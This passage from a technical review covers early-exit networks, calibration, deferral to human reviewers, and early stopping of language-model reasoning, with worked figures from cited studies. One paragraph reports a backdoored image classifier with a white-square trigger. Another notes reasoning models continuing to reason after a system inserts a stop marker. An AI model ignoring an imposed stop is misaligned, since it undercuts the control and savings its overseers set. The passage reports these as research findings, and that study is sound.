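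The 12% figure alone doesn't establish overconfidence, although they treat it that way. Suppose 60% of cases have a confidence of 0.8 and the rest are below 0.7. A perfectly calibrated classifier would get a fifth of that 60% wrong, which is 12% of all cases. If only 30% of cases were above 0.7, the same 12% would mean that 40% of the confident answers were wrong. Judging a threshold of 0.7 requires the error rate among the cases that exit, which is the 12% divided by the share of cases that exit.

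To fix this, they multiply confidence by a learned reliability score. A single linear layer, shared by all exits, computes this score from the exit's class probabilities and its position in the network. Training multiplies each case's loss by one plus its reliability score, which pushes scores down on high-loss cases. A penalty keeps the layer from giving every case a low score. During use, an algorithm picks among ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1, favoring those that give a high product of confidence and reliability without sending cases too deep into the network.

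The product did better than confidence alone. On image captions, both versions ran 1.79 times as fast as the full model, but the overlap with human captions (BLEU-4) was 43.3 with the product and 39.2 with confidence. On QNLI, the method was 92.4% accurate, compared with 92.0% for the full network, and its average speedup over six language tasks was 1.85 times. But it sometimes exceeded its error limit, as on dialogue summaries, where it lost 1.5% in quality with the limit set at 1%.

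The reliability score is also less suited to QNLI than to tasks with many classes. With only two classes, one probability determines the other, so two cases with the same predicted answer and confidence at the same layer get the same reliability score, even if one is right and the other wrong. The score can reduce trust in the fourth layer as a whole but can't identify the 12%.

### When more layers lose the right answer

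An early-exit network can be more accurate than the full network because later layers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, call this the destructive effect of overthinking, and they call it wasteful when the extra layers leave a right answer unchanged. They added six intermediate classifiers to each of four kinds of image network. On Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16's final classifier was 59% accurate, but at least one of its seven classifiers was right for 75% of the images. So an earlier classifier had been right on about two in five of the images that the final classifier got wrong. Across all their networks and datasets, the highest such share was about half.

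No real stopping rule could reach that 75%. If a picture could equally well be a cat or a dog and the classifiers switch between the two, one of them will be right, but no rule could tell which from the picture. Stopping based on confidence recovers little of the difference. Right answers that the network later replaced with wrong ones had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other right answers, so a confidence threshold usually sends these pictures on to later classifiers. With the original VGG-16 frozen, the best threshold raised accuracy by only 1.8 points.

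Disagreement between classifiers is more useful than confidence for spotting mistakes. Kaya and colleagues added up the differences between the final classifier's probabilities and those of each intermediate classifier. Only 5.5% of VGG-16's wrong answers had less disagreement than the average right answer, whereas 24% had higher confidence than the average right answer. Measuring disagreement this way requires running every layer, so it can help decide whether to pass a picture to a person but can't save computation.

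Another test used a network that an attacker had trained to label any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On pictures with the square, the fourth intermediate classifier was still 87% accurate, but accuracy fell to 76%, 38% and finally 12% at later classifiers. With early exits at a threshold of 0.8, the network classified 84% of these pictures correctly.

Predictions for individual images can get worse at later exits, even in networks built for early exits. Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, studied MSDNet on CIFAR-100. Average accuracy rose at every exit, but for about 25% of the images, the probability of the true class dropped by at least 0.5 between one exit and a later one, and about 30% went from a right answer to a wrong one. For one image, the probability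 of the true class was about 75% at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last. Continuing to a later exit when confidence is low therefore uses more computation and can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Their remedy is to combine all the exits so far by multiplying their raw scores:

pₘ(y) ∝ Πᵢ₌₁ᵐ max(fᵢ(y), 0)^(i/M)

Here fᵢ(y) is exit i's raw score for class y, and M is the number of exits. A negative score at any exit permanently eliminates a class, and later exits have more weight. In the cat example, with four exits including the last, the cat's probability at the first three becomes 0.38, 0.51 and 0.76, instead of 0.55, 0.77 and 0.96.

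Jazbec and colleagues' method reduced how often a CIFAR-100 image was classified correctly at one exit and wrongly at a later one, from about 30% of images to 13%, without lowering average accuracy. But it worsened ECE at the early exits, because their probabilities start out too low. Temperature scaling at every exit also made the predictions steadier, but by less. They designed the method for devices that may have to interrupt the network at any moment, and in preliminary tests it helped less when the network itself determined where to exit.

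### Calibration methods that hurt failure prediction

Some methods that lower ECE make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, compared ordinary training with several alternatives, including mixup (training on blends of two images), label smoothing (training toward a target slightly below 100%) and focal loss (giving less weight to examples the network already classifies well). *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) concludes that many popular calibration methods hinder failure prediction more than they help, including both methods that change the training and methods that adjust the confidence afterward.

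A likely reason is that a method can reduce overconfidence by lowering the confidence of right answers until it overlaps with the confidence of wrong ones. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every image the same confidence.

Rabanser and Papernot note that these results conflict with those of Galil and colleagues, who found that temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC on ImageNet, and argue that the effect depends on how a particular method changes the ranking. An engineer who has recalibrated an exit should therefore check its AUROC as well as its ECE.

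### Measuring the cases that exit

A more direct test is to count the errors among the cases that exit. For the 1,000 pictures in the first table, the results at different thresholds are:

| Threshold | Share answered | Error implied by confidence | Observed error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 10% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 5.5–17.4% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 4.3–9.1% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 10.9% | 12.1% | 9.9–14.8% |
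| none | 100% | 19.6% | 20.5% | 18.1–23.1% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the textbook formula when errors are few. The problem is obvious in the first row, even with only 100 exits. The table also shows that raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.97 makes the answers worse, which neither ECE nor AUROC would show.

The cases for this test should be separate from those used to choose the threshold and should go through the exits in order. Even with no errors, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases. If the aim is only to save computation, the errors that matter are the ones a later exit would have corrected. The stopping score of Kubaty and colleagues is based on this idea.

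The bound from Rabanser and Papernot helps explain the errors in the row at 0.99 of the first table. With 10% of the pictures answered, a perfect oracle would make no mistakes, so this classifier's accuracy is 10 points below the oracle's. If all pictures in a row have the same chance of being classified correctly, the best 100 to accept are those in the row at 0.95. Accepting the row at 0.99 instead lowers accuracy by 5 points, which is the ranking term. The other 5 points come from noisy labels or limited capacity, and reordering the pictures cannot remove them. At a threshold of 0.90, the ranking term is zero because the 400 accepted pictures are also the best 400.

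Each term has its own remedy. Rabanser and Papernot suggest collecting repeated labels if the labels are noisy, and using a larger model or training the current one to imitate a stronger one if the model's capacity is limited. Fixing a bad ranking requires a score that uses more information than the confidence, and reducing sampling error requires more validation data.

The engineer should also break the errors down by group, since a low average can hide a high error rate in one group, such as children. If nobody knows which groups to check, the engineer can use the decision tree from Perez-Lebel and colleagues to find candidates, as long as fresh cases confirm them. Error rates for small groups remain uncertain, however, since a group with 20 exits and no errors could still have a true error rate of almost 14%.

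## Whether the signal holds when inputs change

Engineers fit thresholds, temperatures and guarantees on held-out data, but the inputs may be different when the network is in use. A lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or someone gives a drawing to a network trained on photographs. If confidence stays high while accuracy falls, the network stops on wrong answers. If confidence falls too, the network runs more layers or defers more cases, so it saves less work. Researchers have observed both outcomes, even for the same kind of damage to the inputs.

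### High confidence far from the training data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) is the standard evidence that calibration gets worse when inputs change, though it measured only final outputs, not those of intermediate classifiers. The study corrupted test images with blur, noise and similar damage at five levels of severity. As severity rose, accuracy and calibration both got worse. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but much less well on damaged ones, and averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks held up best.

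Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) explained an extreme form of the problem in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. ReLU units, which most image networks used at the time, leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

1. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so its raw scores are a linear function of the input.
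2. Multiply an input by a growing number α. Beyond some point no unit switches any more, and each raw score changes at a constant rate as α grows.
3. The rates almost always differ between classes, so the gaps between scores widen without limit, and the softmax pushes the highest probability toward 1.

Suppose the scores for cat, dog and fox are 2α, α and 0.5α. Confidence in "cat" is 0.63 at α = 1, 0.94 at α = 3 and above 0.9999 at α = 10. A temperature of 2 only delays this increase, so confidence reaches 0.94 at α = 6 instead of α = 3. An exit halfway through a ReLU network is a shorter ReLU network, so the same argument applies to it.

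With the Laplace correction of Meronen and colleagues, confidence can approach a limit below 1 as α grows. The uncertainty in the raw scores also grows with α, so each random draw gives nearly all the probability to one class, but not always the same class. If that class is "cat" in 80% of the draws, the average confidence in "cat" approaches 0.8 instead of 1.

Real pictures can't go arbitrarily far from the training data, since pixels have a maximum brightness. Transformers also rescale their internal states at every layer, so the second step doesn't hold for them. The theorem proves that confidence can be meaninglessly high, but it can't be used to predict how a network will respond to a foggy photograph.

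### Early exits on damaged pictures

The most direct test is in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* (2022), which added six early exits to each of two image networks, trained them on clean CIFAR images, and tested them on fifteen kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. Calibration error rose at every exit on the corrupted images.

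On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer ResNet without early exits was 91.2% accurate on clean pictures and 66.7% accurate on corrupted ones. In the version with early exits, at least one exit was right for 96.3% of the clean pictures and 80.1% of the corrupted ones. A perfect stopping rule could have gained 5 points over the network without exits on clean pictures and 13 on corrupted ones. The real rules gained about 1 point over the last layer on corrupted pictures. Some of the remaining 12 points were unattainable, because exits disagree more on corrupted pictures, which makes it more likely that one is right by chance.

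The real rules made two kinds of mistake more often on corrupted pictures. They stopped before the first exit that would have been right, or they continued past a right answer and stopped at a wrong one. Raising the threshold reduced the first kind but increased the second, so the gap to the perfect rule stayed about the same. Using agreement between consecutive exits didn't help, nor did checking whether the most similar training pictures get the same label. The latter rule also stopped too soon, because corrupted pictures often lay close to training pictures of a wrong class.

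Studies differ on whether damaged inputs make a network stop sooner or later. Pacheco, Oliveira and Couto (2021), in *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images*, split a small image network between a device and a cloud server and used a confidence threshold of 0.8. Blur and noise lowered confidence, so the device sent more images to the cloud. That is the safer way to fail, but at the strongest blur, exits trained on clean images kept more images on the device than exits trained on blurred images did, and misclassified more of them.

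Khazem also argues that corrupted pictures go deeper because their confidence falls, but doesn't report what share of pictures left at each exit or whether the risk limit held. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the first exit had an error of 30.2% and the last 20.9%, so the overall error depends heavily on how many pictures left at the first. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) likewise found that the first model in a two-model cascade passed on more cases when its photographs were degraded.

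Image captioning showed the opposite. Bajpai and Hanawal added random noise to photographs and compared their online thresholds with CALM, whose threshold comes from risk control, and with JEI-DNN's learned gates. The table gives the overlap with human captions (BLEU-4):

| Noise | Full network | CALM | JEI-DNN | Online thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 41.8 | 38.2 | 43.3 |
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 41.3 |
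| 0.5 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| 1.0 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 26.1 | 35.0 |

From the lowest to the highest level of image noise, CALM and JEI-DNN stopped sooner even though their captions got worse. CALM's speedup rose from 1.55 to 1.72 and JEI-DNN's from 1.58 to 1.74. The loss from stopping early, compared with the full network, grew from 2.2 to 4.9 points for CALM and from 5.8 to 10.3 for JEI-DNN. A possible reason is that a captioning model chooses each word partly from the preceding words, which image noise doesn't affect, so it can stay fluent and confident while describing the wrong thing.

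### From photographs to sketches

The best recent test is in the 2026 version of Kubaty and colleagues' paper. They trained an early-exit ResNet-34 on photographs, calibrated it by fitting a temperature to each exit, and tested it on the same classes in five other styles. EEFP is the probability that an image on which the network should stop scores higher than one on which it should continue. The accuracy and EEFP figures are for the calibrated network.

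| Test images | Accuracy at 50% of computation | ECE before scaling | ECE after | EEFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.9% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Clip art | 29.4% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Infographics | 11.0% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Paintings | 26.7% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Quick drawings | 1.9% | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Sketches | 17.5% | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the calibration error on photographs but increased it on all five new styles. The paper's text describes this increase as a decrease, which contradicts its own figures. The most likely explanation is that the network began underconfident, because its training images included blends of two pictures and pictures with parts erased. Scaling would then have raised its confidence to suit photographs, while its original low confidence happened to suit clip art, which would explain the ECE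 of 0.04 there before scaling.

The worse ECE hardly affected accuracy for a given amount of computation. In the fifteen comparisons on new styles, calibration changed accuracy by between −0.37 and +0.45 points, and by +0.07 on average. But these comparisons hold computation fixed, so they don't show what happens when someone keeps the old threshold.

The fall in EEFP is a more serious problem than the rise in ECE. At an EEFP of 0.55, the score barely distinguishes images that should stop from those that should continue, and changing the threshold can't correct a bad ranking. The small networks that predict the best decision did only slightly better, with EEFP between 0.54 and 0.66, though they beat calibrated confidence on accuracy in ten of the fifteen comparisons. Their ECE rose to between 0.51 and 0.76, partly because their score is meant to be high when every exit is wrong, which is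 often the case on sketches. An engineer who used this score to choose which cases a person reviews would therefore miss many mistakes.

None of this evidence shows whether changed inputs affect early exits more than the last one. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) gives indirect evidence from the final outputs of four separate ResNets of increasing depth. On clean CIFAR-10 images, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 to 0.06 for all four. On corrupted images, where accuracy was 20% to 27%, ECE was 0.25 to 0.28 for the three shallower networks and 0.43 for the deepest. Shallow exits may therefore stay better calibrated than deep ones on corrupted images, but an exit shares its layers with a deeper network, so it may behave differently from a shallow network trained alone.

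### The assumption behind each repair

A fitted temperature corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on the calibration images. If accuracy falls on new images but the raw scores don't, the temperature is too low, and this can't be detected from the scores.

The confidence-to-accuracy lookup has the same weakness, as Mofakhami and colleagues concede. Suppose that when an exit's confidence is near 0.87, it is right on 80% of clean pictures but only 50% of blurred ones. With a target accuracy of 73%, the network stops on both kinds.

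Risk control relies on a statistical argument instead of trust in the confidence, but Jazbec and colleagues assume that calibration cases and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Even a change in the mix of cases violates this assumption. Suppose stopping early lowers accuracy by 1 point on sharp scans and 20 points on blurred ones. If 10% of the calibration scans are blurred, the average loss is 2.9 points, within a 5-point limit. If 40% of the scans in use are blurred, the average loss is 8.6 points, which exceeds the limit.

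An engineer who knows the new proportions can calculate that 8.6 from the old data and choose a stricter threshold. This works only when the new inputs are a different mix of kinds already in the old data. If that data contains only photographs, the engineer can't use it to calculate the error rate on sketches.

The guarantee also covers only the loss compared with the full network, which may itself do badly on snowy pictures.

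### Training for the damage, or collecting new data

Engineers can train networks for corruption they can foresee. In the 2022 study, retraining the networks with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each picture, improved calibration at the exits and reduced both kinds of stopping mistake, but the gap from the perfect rule was still larger than on clean pictures. A lighter method, which recomputes the network's normalization statistics from incoming pictures, raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by about 10% but hardly improved the stopping decisions.

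Pacheco and colleagues left the main network unchanged and trained separate sets of exits for clean, blurred and noisy images. A small classifier identifies the type of damage and selects the matching set. At the third exit, the matching set stayed above 80% accuracy at every level of blur or noise tested. But exits trained on blur did badly on noise, and the team didn't test mixtures or unforeseen kinds of damage.

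Fresh calibration data is the most dependable remedy when the change lasts. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest updating the lookup continuously. Risk control works well here because its guarantee doesn't require the *training* data to resemble the new cases. An engineer can keep a network trained on one hospital's scans and recalibrate its threshold on scans from another.

Calibrating with labeled cases takes time. A doctor who labels 50 cases a week would take six weeks to collect the 299 error-free cases needed to show an error rate below 1%, and the scanner may change again before then. Calibrating against the full network's answers needs no labels, but it is least useful when the full network is unreliable, like the ResNet that fell to 67%.

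Tracking the share of inputs that leave at each exit can show, without extra work, that new data may be needed. If 53% of calibration images left at the first exit and only 45% of the latest 1,000 do, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. A rise to 61% would be just as suspicious, given what happened with the captions. Stable shares are only weak evidence that the classifiers are still accurate, since confidence can stay the same while accuracy collapses.

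### Thresholds that update themselves

Bajpai and Hanawal's online method needs no labels because it calculates each threshold's reward as confidence times the learned reliability score, minus a small penalty for depth. It favors the threshold with the highest average reward so far, after adding a bonus for thresholds it has rarely tried. Their earlier captioning system, *CAPEEN* (2024), instead rewards the rise in confidence since the first exit.

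In the caption test, early stopping at the highest noise level lowered the online method's score by only 1.4 points, compared with 4.9 for CALM. But the online method was already 1.5 points ahead of CALM on clean pictures, so adaptation can explain at most part of its 3.5-point lead on noisy ones.

The reward is calculated without the correct answer. Suppose noise makes an early exit right only half the time, but its confidence stays at 0.95 and the reliability score, which was trained on clean images, stays at 0.9. The reward before the penalty is still 0.86, so nothing in it would lead the algorithm to change its choice.

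It also reacts slowly to sudden changes, because it averages over its whole history. If a threshold averaged 0.90 over 9,000 images and now averages 0.60, while the next best averages 0.80, then ignoring the bonus, it takes another 4,500 images for the first threshold's overall average to drop below 0.80. Each caption test used a single noise level, so none of them measured this delay. Counting only recent images would shorten the delay.

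Retraining a network on its own confident predictions can make its calibration worse. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that calibration error tripled on noisy CIFAR-10 images when a method adjusted the network during use to make its predictions more certain. This result may not apply to online thresholds, because it concerns final outputs and changes to the network's weights. It is still a warning, because those thresholds are also set using the network's own confidence.

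### A second gate for unfamiliar inputs

Another option is to check whether the input resembles the training data before checking the classifier's confidence. Mofakhami and colleagues propose an "I don't know" class for this purpose but leave its use with early exits to future work.

Intermediate layers are a natural place for such a check, and two methods use them without requiring the classifier's confidence to be right. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) points out that most detectors use only the final output and so ignore low-level features. Its method looks for each unfamiliar input at the layer where that input stands out most. *Halt the Hallucination* (2026) puts gates at several stages of a network. Each gate computes a score for the input and rejects it if the score falls outside the range found on familiar data, without running the remaining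 stages.

A rejected case should go to a person or a differently trained model. Sending it to the later layers makes less sense because they learned from the same pictures as the classifier that rejected it.

The gate also needs a threshold, and familiar data can be used only to measure how often it rejects ordinary inputs. Suppose it rejects 5% of ordinary inputs and catches 80% of unfamiliar ones, and 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar. Of 10,000 inputs, the gate rejects 495 ordinary and 80 unfamiliar ones, so only about one in seven rejected inputs is unfamiliar. It accepts the other 20 unfamiliar inputs. The 80% is a guess until someone tests the gate on the kinds of unfamiliar input it will receive in use, and attackers can search for altered inputs that it accepts.

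A classifier can also be right about unfamiliar inputs. The ResNet still classified two-thirds of the corrupted pictures correctly, so a gate that rejected them all would discard many correct answers. An engineer should therefore set the gate and exit thresholds together, by counting the errors among cases that pass the gate and then exit. The test data should include images from dirty lenses and new scanners.

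## Stopping and deferring in language models

A photograph may be so blurred that no layer of a network can classify it correctly. As Kubaty and colleagues argue, the network should then stop at once, because more layers won't improve the answer. But the answer is wrong, so a person should also review the photograph. If a high score both stops the network and lets its answer skip review, the user receives the wrong answer.

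Cases that reach an exit come in four kinds, and the two decisions group them differently:

| Kind of case | Stop or continue? | Should a person see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Right now and right later | stop | no |
| Wrong now, right later | continue | no, if the network continues |
| Never right | stop | yes |
| Right now, wrong later | stop | no, if the network stops here |

Suppose that, of 100 cases, the current answer is right in 65, wrong but corrected by later layers in 15, and wrong even after the last layer in 20. A perfect stopping score is high for the 85 cases that more layers wouldn't improve. If all 85 answers go out without review, 20 of them (24%) are wrong. A perfect score for whether the current answer is right is high only for the 65 right answers, but 20 of the other 35 cases then run through every layer and are still wrong.

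One score could decide both when to stop and when to defer if it ranked the cases the network already gets right highest, those it will get right later in the middle, and those it will never get right lowest. The network would answer above an upper threshold, pass the case to a person below a lower one, and continue in between. Confidence in the current answer often can't separate the middle group from the lowest, because the current answer is wrong in both. Separating them requires a prediction about later answers, or waiting to see whether confidence rises.

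Much of the recent work on stopping and deferring concerns language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Every token (a word or piece of a word) still goes through all the layers, so stopping early saves tokens instead of layers.

### When more reasoning spoils a right answer

The fourth kind of case is a problem for methods that assume more reasoning never makes the answer worse. Some of these methods use binary search to find the shortest sufficient chain of reasoning, and the search can fail if the answer changes from right to wrong and back as the chain gets longer.

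It is hard to tell whether further reasoning made a correct answer wrong, because the models' outputs are partly random. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of two points in its reasoning, it will go from right to wrong a quarter of the time by chance. To account for this, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, cut chains of reasoning at random points and generated eight answers at each point. They found drops in correctness larger than their model of this randomness predicted.

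The audit also found that a model sometimes keeps reasoning after a system tries to stop it. The system inserts the marker that normally comes before the answer, but the model continues to reason in the answer itself, which uses up some of the tokens that stopping was meant to save. In other cases the early answer was right, but the reasoning before it gave weaker support for it. That matters to a person who has to check the answer, though it hardly matters for a benchmark score.

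### A probe that ends the reasoning

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" or "alternatively", and tries another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether each of these intermediate answers is correct. They split the reasoning chains at such words, then had another language model find the answer in each piece and compare it with the correct one. The probe takes the last layer's internal state at the end of a piece and outputs the probability that the answer is right. In many of their tests, a linear probe was enough.

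In use, the system stops at the first answer whose score is above a threshold. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| no early stop | 88.6% | – |
| 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The 0.4-point loss at a threshold of 0.85 is about two problems out of 500. At a threshold of 0.80, accuracy was 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens. So the probe clearly picks better stopping points than a fixed schedule.

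Zhang and colleagues describe the probes as highly calibrated, with an ECE below 0.1. This was true for 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 in the other six. Four of those six were on AIME, a harder competition, where each test set had at most 30 problems.

The training loss can also distort the probabilities. Most intermediate answers are right, so the loss gives right answers a different weight from wrong ones. For the model in the table, that weight works out at about 0.6. If the true chance of being right is q, the output that minimizes the loss is

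0.6q / (0.6q + 1 − q),

which turns a true chance of 0.90 into an output of 0.84. The measured ECE was only 0.03 here, so the distortion was small in practice, but a probe trained this way needs a calibration check before anyone reads its output as a probability.

For deferring, the errors among accepted answers matter more than ECE. Zhang and colleagues report them for a single cutoff, presumably 0.5:

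| Model and data | ECE | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH | 0.03 | 88% | 16% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | 0.10 | 38% | 63% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME | 0.13 | 96% | 12% |
| QwQ-32B, grade-school mathematics | 0.03 | 99% | 17% |

The probe with the worst ECE in this table made the best decisions, though on only 25 problems. The QwQ probe had an excellent ECE, but its decisions were hardly better than accepting every answer. On MATH, the figures imply that the probe accepted roughly four in ten of the wrong answers. A threshold of 0.85 should accept fewer of them, but the paper reports only final accuracy for that threshold. The probe is good enough for saving tokens, since final accuracy barely fell, but not for deciding which answers a person can skip checking.

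When the type of problem changed, a probe could still rank well but lose its calibration. A probe trained on logic puzzles and tested on AIME had an AUROC of 0.81, about the same as a probe trained on AIME itself (0.80), but its ECE was 0.31 instead of 0.10. An engineer could keep that probe and refit the threshold on labeled AIME problems. Refitting would not fix a probe trained on grade-school mathematics and tested on logic puzzles, because its AUROC was 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

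### Confidence in a trial answer

*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stopping rule, DEER, that needs no probe. According to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), DEER detects points where the model changes its line of thought and has it write a trial answer there. It measures confidence by taking the model's highest probability at each token of that answer and averaging these values. If the average is above a threshold, the reasoning ends.

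This average can be high even when the whole answer is doubtful. Suppose a trial answer has ten tokens, nine with probability 0.99 and one with 0.50, perhaps a digit that determines whether the answer is right. The average is 0.94, but the probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.99⁹ × 0.50, or about 0.46. The average may still rank answers well, but a threshold of 0.94 doesn't mean that 94% of the accepted answers will be right.

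DEER's confidence was also too high on the Qwen3 models, so the original method also required the model itself to produce the end-of-reasoning marker after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH problems and found that the marker alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence alone. Accuracy alone doesn't show which rule is better, because a rule that stops later will usually be more accurate.

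Trial answers also use tokens, whereas a probe on internal states needs none. Mathematical answers are short, but Nguyen and colleagues found that answers to coding tasks averaged around 600 tokens. Ten complete trial answers would therefore use about 6,000 tokens, possibly more than stopping early saves.

### Giving up on a schedule

*Conformal Thinking* comes closest to the scheme with two thresholds. The system stops and answers when confidence rises above the upper threshold. It gives up when confidence is below the lower one, which rises as the model writes more:

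lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(w − sB)))

Here w is the number of tokens so far and B is the token budget. The threshold climbs from about l to about u, c sets how steeply it climbs, and s sets where in the budget the climb happens. In an invented example with l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5, c = 0.001 and a budget of 10,000 tokens, the threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. The low early threshold gives a hard problem time to develop, and the later rise limits that time.

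Each threshold has its own loss. The loss for stopping confidently on a wrong answer is 1. The loss for giving up is the share of steps, from that step on, at which the model would have had the right answer. If the system gives up at step 6 of 10, and the answer would have been right only at steps 9 and 10, the loss is 2/5 = 0.4.

That second loss is lenient. If the system abandons a problem whose answer would have been right only at step 10, the loss is 0.2, although the user gets no answer. If every abandoned problem were like that, a 5% limit would let the system abandon a quarter of all problems, even though it would have solved those problems.

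To set a threshold, the engineer runs n labeled problems and requires

measured loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit and δ the accepted chance of exceeding it. With 50 problems and δ = 0.1, the added margin is 0.15, so no threshold can pass a 10% limit, even with no errors at all. With 1,000 problems the margin is 0.03. In 40 random splits of AIME problems, each with 50 for setting the thresholds, this rule kept the test losses below the limit, while thresholds set without the margin often exceeded it.

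The guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same source and that the true losses change in only one direction as the thresholds move. The margin is strictly valid for only one candidate threshold. Searching over 100 candidates with 50 problems would require a margin of 0.26, but the team used the simpler single-candidate margin.

The upper threshold limits the loss, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of *all* problems. Suppose the system answers 40 of 100 problems confidently and gets 4 wrong. The loss is 4%, but 10% of the answers users receive are wrong. If the lower threshold then removes 20 of the right answers, the loss is still 4%, but the error rate among the remaining answers rises to 20%.

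The lower threshold is most useful when the model can't solve many of the problems. The team checked which AIME problems and graduate-level science questions Qwen3-8B could solve with its full budget, then mixed the two sets in different proportions. When three-quarters of the problems were solvable, the upper threshold alone gave most of the token savings. When half or fewer were solvable, many runs never reached the upper threshold and used the entire budget, so adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy. Runs on solvable problems mostly stopped at the upper threshold, and runs on unsolvable ones mostly stopped at the lower.

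When measuring accuracy, the team counted abandoned problems as wrong. A deployed system could pass them to a person instead, so a problem abandoned by mistake at the lower threshold would take some of that person's time but could still be answered. Thresholds set on problems with short reasoning worked poorly on problems with long reasoning, because the schedule depends on how long the model usually takes.

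### Stop first, then decide what to release

The two decisions can also be made one after the other. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, force the model to stop reasoning in time to answer within a fixed budget, and only then decide whether to release the answer. These are their results for Qwen3-8B on Omni-MATH, a set of hard competition problems, with a budget of about 4,000 tokens per problem. The last column follows from the others.

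| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of released answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forced stop | 10.0% | 1.7% | 88.3% | 14% |
| Forced stop | 22.7% | 18.7% | 58.7% | 45% |
| Forced stop, after training for it | 29.3% | 30.3% | 40.3% | 51% |
| The same, releasing only low-doubt answers | 16.7% | 5.8% | 77.5% | 26% |

When the model was forced to stop, it gave more than twice as many right answers and eleven times as many wrong ones. Before, it had run out of tokens on most of those problems. The extra wrong answers might outweigh the gain in right ones for someone who has to act on the answers without checking them.

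The doubt score uses the model's own token probabilities. Each token of the written answer has a surprise of −log p, and the score is the average of the largest tenth of these values. In the ten-token example above, the score is the doubtful digit's surprise of 0.69, undiluted by the nine safe tokens. This score ranked answers no better than the plain average over all tokens, and each did better in 18 of 36 comparisons. On this dataset, both ranked answers better than a score that used only the final boxed result, which had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the largest-tenth score.

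Conformal risk control sets the cutoff. With 300 calibration problems and a limit of 6.5%, the cutoff may let through at most 18 wrong answers, which keeps the expected rate of wrong answers let through at or below 19/301, or 6.3%. The formula was flawed for early exits because a later exit can replace a right answer with a wrong one. That can't happen here because the answer is already fixed, and a stricter cutoff can only withhold it.

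As in *Conformal Thinking*, the limit applies to wrong released answers as a share of all problems, so a rate of 5.8% can satisfy it even though 26% of the released answers are wrong. Chen and Li also tried to certify, with high probability, a limit on the error rate among released answers. On Omni-MATH, only 3 of 72 attempts with this score succeeded, all with a limit of 30%. With ten cutoffs to test, certifying a limit of 10% requires at least 44 released answers, even if all of them are correct.

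About a third of the answers that the cutoff withheld were right. If a person took over everything the system didn't answer, that person would have to handle more than three-quarters of the problems.

Training for both goals worked less well. On DAPO, another set of mathematics problems, penalizing wrong answers during training reduced them from 18.9% to 10.2%, but also reduced right answers from 41.4% to 29.4%. The model ran out of tokens on 58% of problems, up from 36%, because unfinished answers were not penalized. Training for right answers alone and adding the cutoff afterward did better on both counts, with 33.9% right and 7.1% wrong.

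### Passing questions to a larger model

In the cascade of Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, a small model passes on questions where a large model's confidence is much higher than its own. The team calibrates both models on labeled data, then sorts that data by the small model's confidence and divides it into groups of equal size. In each group they subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's. An invented example with three groups:

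| Small model's confidence | Large model's confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

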